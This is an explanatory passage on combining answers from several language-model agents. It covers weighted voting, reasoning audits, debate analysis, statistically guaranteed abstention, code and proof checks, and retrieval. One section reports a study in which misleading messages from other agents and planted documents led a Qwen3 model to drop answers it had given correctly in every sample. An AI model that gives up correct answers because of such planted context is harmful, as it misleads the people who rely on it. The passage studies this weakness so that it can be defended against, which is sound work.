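On two-option questions, a voter who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. Two of the weaker voters have a combined weight of 0.81, so they can't outvote the stronger one. The weighted vote of these three is right 95% of the time, compared with 81.6% when all three count equally.

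These weights require each model's accuracy, which normally takes an answer key. Ai and colleagues estimate it from how often the models agree. Two independent models with accuracies $x_i$ and $x_j$ agree with probability

$$x_ix_j+\frac{(1-x_i)(1-x_j)}{K-1}$$

With three or more models, a program can look for the accuracies that best fit how often each pair agrees. Suppose models A, B and C answer two-option questions. A and B agree on 74% of them, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If all three are better than chance, the only accuracies that fit are 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C.

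Shared errors can badly mislead this calculation. Suppose B and C are as accurate as before but make many of the same mistakes, so that they agree on 80% of questions:

| Model | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if B and C share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 82% |

The best model now gets the lowest weight, because the method mistakes B and C's common errors for accuracy.

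On real data the method still did better than a plain vote. With GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, it raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.7% on UltraFeedback, from 89.3% to 90.4% on MMLU, and from 85.2% to 85.8% on predicting whether women in an Indian health programme would listen to a recorded message. The best single model on MMLU was more accurate than either, at 91.0%.

The gain was larger on 13,886 MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. The plain vote was right on 17.2% of these and the weighted vote on 24.8%. The right answer could get at most two votes on these questions, so the plain vote could be right only through a lucky tie-break. Much of the improvement may come from settling ties in favour of the stronger models, which helps only if at least one of them is right.

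### Comparing the reasoning behind the votes

A vote ignores the reasoning that agents usually write out. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, a system that uses this reasoning. A program splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps with similar meanings, which produces a tree that branches wherever the agents diverge. At each split, another model reads the steps before it and the next few steps on each branch, then chooses the better-supported one.

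In one example about ordering pizza, most agents reached a wrong answer. One line of reasoning mixed up quantities for pizzas of different sizes, and another counted a person named Kate without justification. The auditing model rejected both and chose the minority's correct answer.

AgentAuditor needs the agents' full reasoning and an auditing model, which Yang and colleagues trained on cases with known answers. Across four multi-agent frameworks and four benchmarks, it was on average about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. On GSM8K questions where the majority was wrong and a minority was right, it chose the right answer 65% of the time. It also overturned about 3% of correct majorities, which matters because they are much more common. On AMC, a harder mathematics set, it chose the right answer in 82% of the cases where only a minority had it, but that percentage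 could come from as few as 11 questions.

The agents were small models with at most 8 billion parameters. When Yang and colleagues used the strongest of them, Qwen2.5 7B, the gain on GSM8K was only 0.4 to 0.7 points, because the majority was already right on more than 92% of questions.

*Minority Sentinel* instead examines how the agents behaved in a debate. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions and ended with a 2–1 split on 686. The lone agent was right in 25.5% of those splits, so always siding with it would have greatly reduced accuracy, but a perfect rule for when to side with it would have raised accuracy by 10.0 points.

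A small program based on decision trees learned to spot these cases from 22 features of the debate, such as how often agents changed position and whether the minority kept introducing new arguments. It overturned 48 votes, 39 correctly and 9 incorrectly, which raised accuracy by 1.71 points. GPT-4o, given the same debates to judge, corrected 70 votes but made 94 correct ones wrong, which lowered accuracy by 1.37 points.

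The method requires records of past debates with known answers. Its reported gain is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose a separate cutoff for each benchmark using the same predictions they then scored. With one cutoff for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.08 points.

### When no voter has the right answer

All these rules choose among the voters' answers. If all five agents say 1871, every weighting gives 1871 the whole vote. The surprisingly popular rule can't pick 1874 either, because an answer with no votes can't exceed its predicted vote share. AgentAuditor may find different lines of reasoning, but all of them lead to 1871. *Minority Sentinel* can't choose a minority answer because there isn't one.

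In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) drew 16 samples from each of three open reasoning models for each of 150 competition mathematics questions. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 samples only 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). Even a perfect rule for selecting among the samples would have left more than half of these errors uncorrected.

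The researchers then drew eight more responses and replaced the answer chosen by vote if enough of them agreed on a different one. More responses from the same model rarely changed the result. Responses from a more accurate model corrected up to 9 answers per 100, but using that model alone would have worked better. In pairs that included the weakest of the three models, a vote over the stronger model's eight responses was always more accurate than the combination.

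### Abstaining with a guarantee

A system can avoid giving a wrong answer even when it can't find the right one. In Kostka and Chudziak (2026), *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification*, the system scores each claim, lowers the score when the agents' assessments differ, and accepts only claims that score above a threshold. A procedure called Learn Then Test sets the threshold using claims whose truth is already known. For each possible threshold, it counts how many of the accepted claims are false and keeps the threshold only if the count is too low to be plausibly due to luck.

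For example, suppose a threshold accepts 149 known claims and all of them are true. If 2% or more of the claims it accepts were false in the long run, the chance of finding no false claims among 149 would be less than 5%. The developer therefore has good evidence that the long-run rate of false claims is below 2%.

The guarantee limits the expected false discovery rate, the share of accepted claims that are false. With the limit set at 2%, Kostka and Chudziak's method accepted 71.7% of the claims it should have accepted (its recall), compared with 47.4% for simpler methods.

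Learn Then Test assumes that the known claims and the new ones are independent draws from the same population. *GridAnchor* (2026) uses a related method to flag bad claims by agents that run energy systems, and warns that the method's assumptions can fail when the seasons change or a developer replaces an agent. Likewise, the guarantee for a threshold set on questions about famous buildings does not extend to questions about obscure lighthouses.

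Shared errors count towards the limit, because the known claims include some that all the agents get wrong. But the guarantee is an average over many claims, so it doesn't identify the false ones, which may be concentrated in one topic. Agreement alone may also be too weak a signal to meet a strict limit. Kohli's nine judges were wrong in 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts, so a system that used only the number of agreeing judges would have had to accept nothing to meet a 2% limit.

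*From Debate to Decision* (2026) tests a system that can abstain after its agents debate. The system calculates which answers it can't rule out at a chosen error rate, and it acts only if one answer is left. When the agents had reached a consensus, it held back 81.9% of the 586 wrong answers (about 480), but also 31.9% of the 3,434 right ones (about 1,095). Abstaining reduced the share of wrong answers among those it acted on from 14.6% to 4.3%.

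A fixed confidence cutoff stopped nearly as many wrong answers (79.4%) and held back fewer right ones (26.8%). The more complicated method offers a statistical guarantee, which is a reason to use it, but on these figures it wasn't clearly better at catching errors.

### Running code and checking proofs

An external check compares an answer with something other than a model's opinion. For a calculation, this can be the output of a program. Ma and Zhang had each model write eight programs for every question and replaced the majority answer if at least six programs returned the same alternative. This corrected about 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong. Requiring only five programs to agree corrected 2.8 per 100 but made 0.7 correct answers wrong.

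The gain is modest and comes from few questions, but the programs found right answers that more reasoning from the same model mostly missed. Running a program avoids slips in a long calculation but doesn't check whether the program solves the right problem, so a model that misreads the question may write eight programs with the same misreading. Knight and Leveson's programmers made shared mistakes of this kind in code that ran well.

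Proof assistants such as Lean provide a stricter check. A model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program verifies every step. The program rejects an invalid step even if every model accepts it. The remaining risk is that the formal theorem doesn't match the original question, so a person still needs to compare the two.

### Looking up the answer

An agent can't calculate when a lighthouse opened, so it has to find a source. In Pagadala and colleagues' tests, adding the decisive passage to the context raised Qwen3.5's accuracy by 51 points. A bad source can lower accuracy by a comparable amount.

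*Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 995 factual questions that it had answered correctly in all 30 samples. Adding misleading material to the context reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. In one example, the model had consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis after reading messages in which other agents agreed on Palis.

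The main experiments tested misleading messages from other agents and misleading documents separately, and a single item had a smaller effect. One misleading message from another agent lowered Qwen3's accuracy by 17.6 points on facts where it also answered related questions well, and by 28.8 points where it did not. Still, the result shows that when all samples agree on a right answer, a false page can make them all switch to a wrong one.

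### When every agent reads the same faulty page

Searching can give agents a shared error that none of them had before. *Mitigating Hallucination on Hallucination in RAG via Ensemble Voting* (Xie and Sun, 2026) describes a system called VOTE-RAG in which this could easily happen. Three agents each write a search query, and a program pools all the documents they find. Three agents then read the same pool, answer separately and vote.

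If one of those documents wrongly dates the lighthouse to 1871, it can mislead all three agents, even though they never see one another's answers. Suppose three agents who rely on memory are each wrong 20% of the time, and agents who find a document always believe it:

| What the agents use | One agent is wrong | The vote is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, with independent errors | 20% | 10.4% |
| The same document, which is wrong 5% of the time | 5% | 5% |
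| Separate documents, each independently wrong 5% of the time | 5% | 0.7% |

The shared document still halves the vote's error rate compared with no document. But every remaining error is unanimous, so adding voters can't remove it. Separate documents do much better in the table, provided they don't all copy the same mistake.

Xie and Sun tested VOTE-RAG with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six datasets. Compared with a single search and a single answer, VOTE-RAG changed accuracy by −1.0, +0.3 and +1.3 points on three sets of general factual questions, all small enough to be due to chance. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where each answer combines facts from several pages, accuracy rose from 14.8% to 28.6%. The extra queries probably explain much of that gain, because they can bring in pages that a single search would miss. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the queries from that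 of the vote, or measure how often a faulty document misled all three agents.

A checking agent may miss the error because it has read the same page, and it can go wrong even with good evidence. Li, Zhang and colleagues write in *MARCH* that models tend to reproduce the original error when they check an answer against retrieved documents. A developer could reduce this risk by having the checker do its own search for when the lighthouse opened, without seeing the earlier answer.

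### Choosing which answers to check

Searches and human reviewers cost money, so many systems use them only when the models seem unsure. The system in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), for instance, retrieves documents only when the model's confidence is low. This saves effort on easy questions, but a confident error would probably never trigger a search. Sending human reviewers only the questions on which agents disagree has the same weakness. When Kohli's nine judges were all wrong, they disagreed less than half the time.

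A developer can catch some errors that every voter shares by checking a random sample of unanimous answers. If 5% of unanimous answers are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. Most of the other errors will still get through, but the sample gives the developer an estimate of how common they are, which the votes can't provide.

A human reviewer also has to check the answer against something outside it, because a false statement can be as convincing as a true one, as the invented cases in *Lacey* were.
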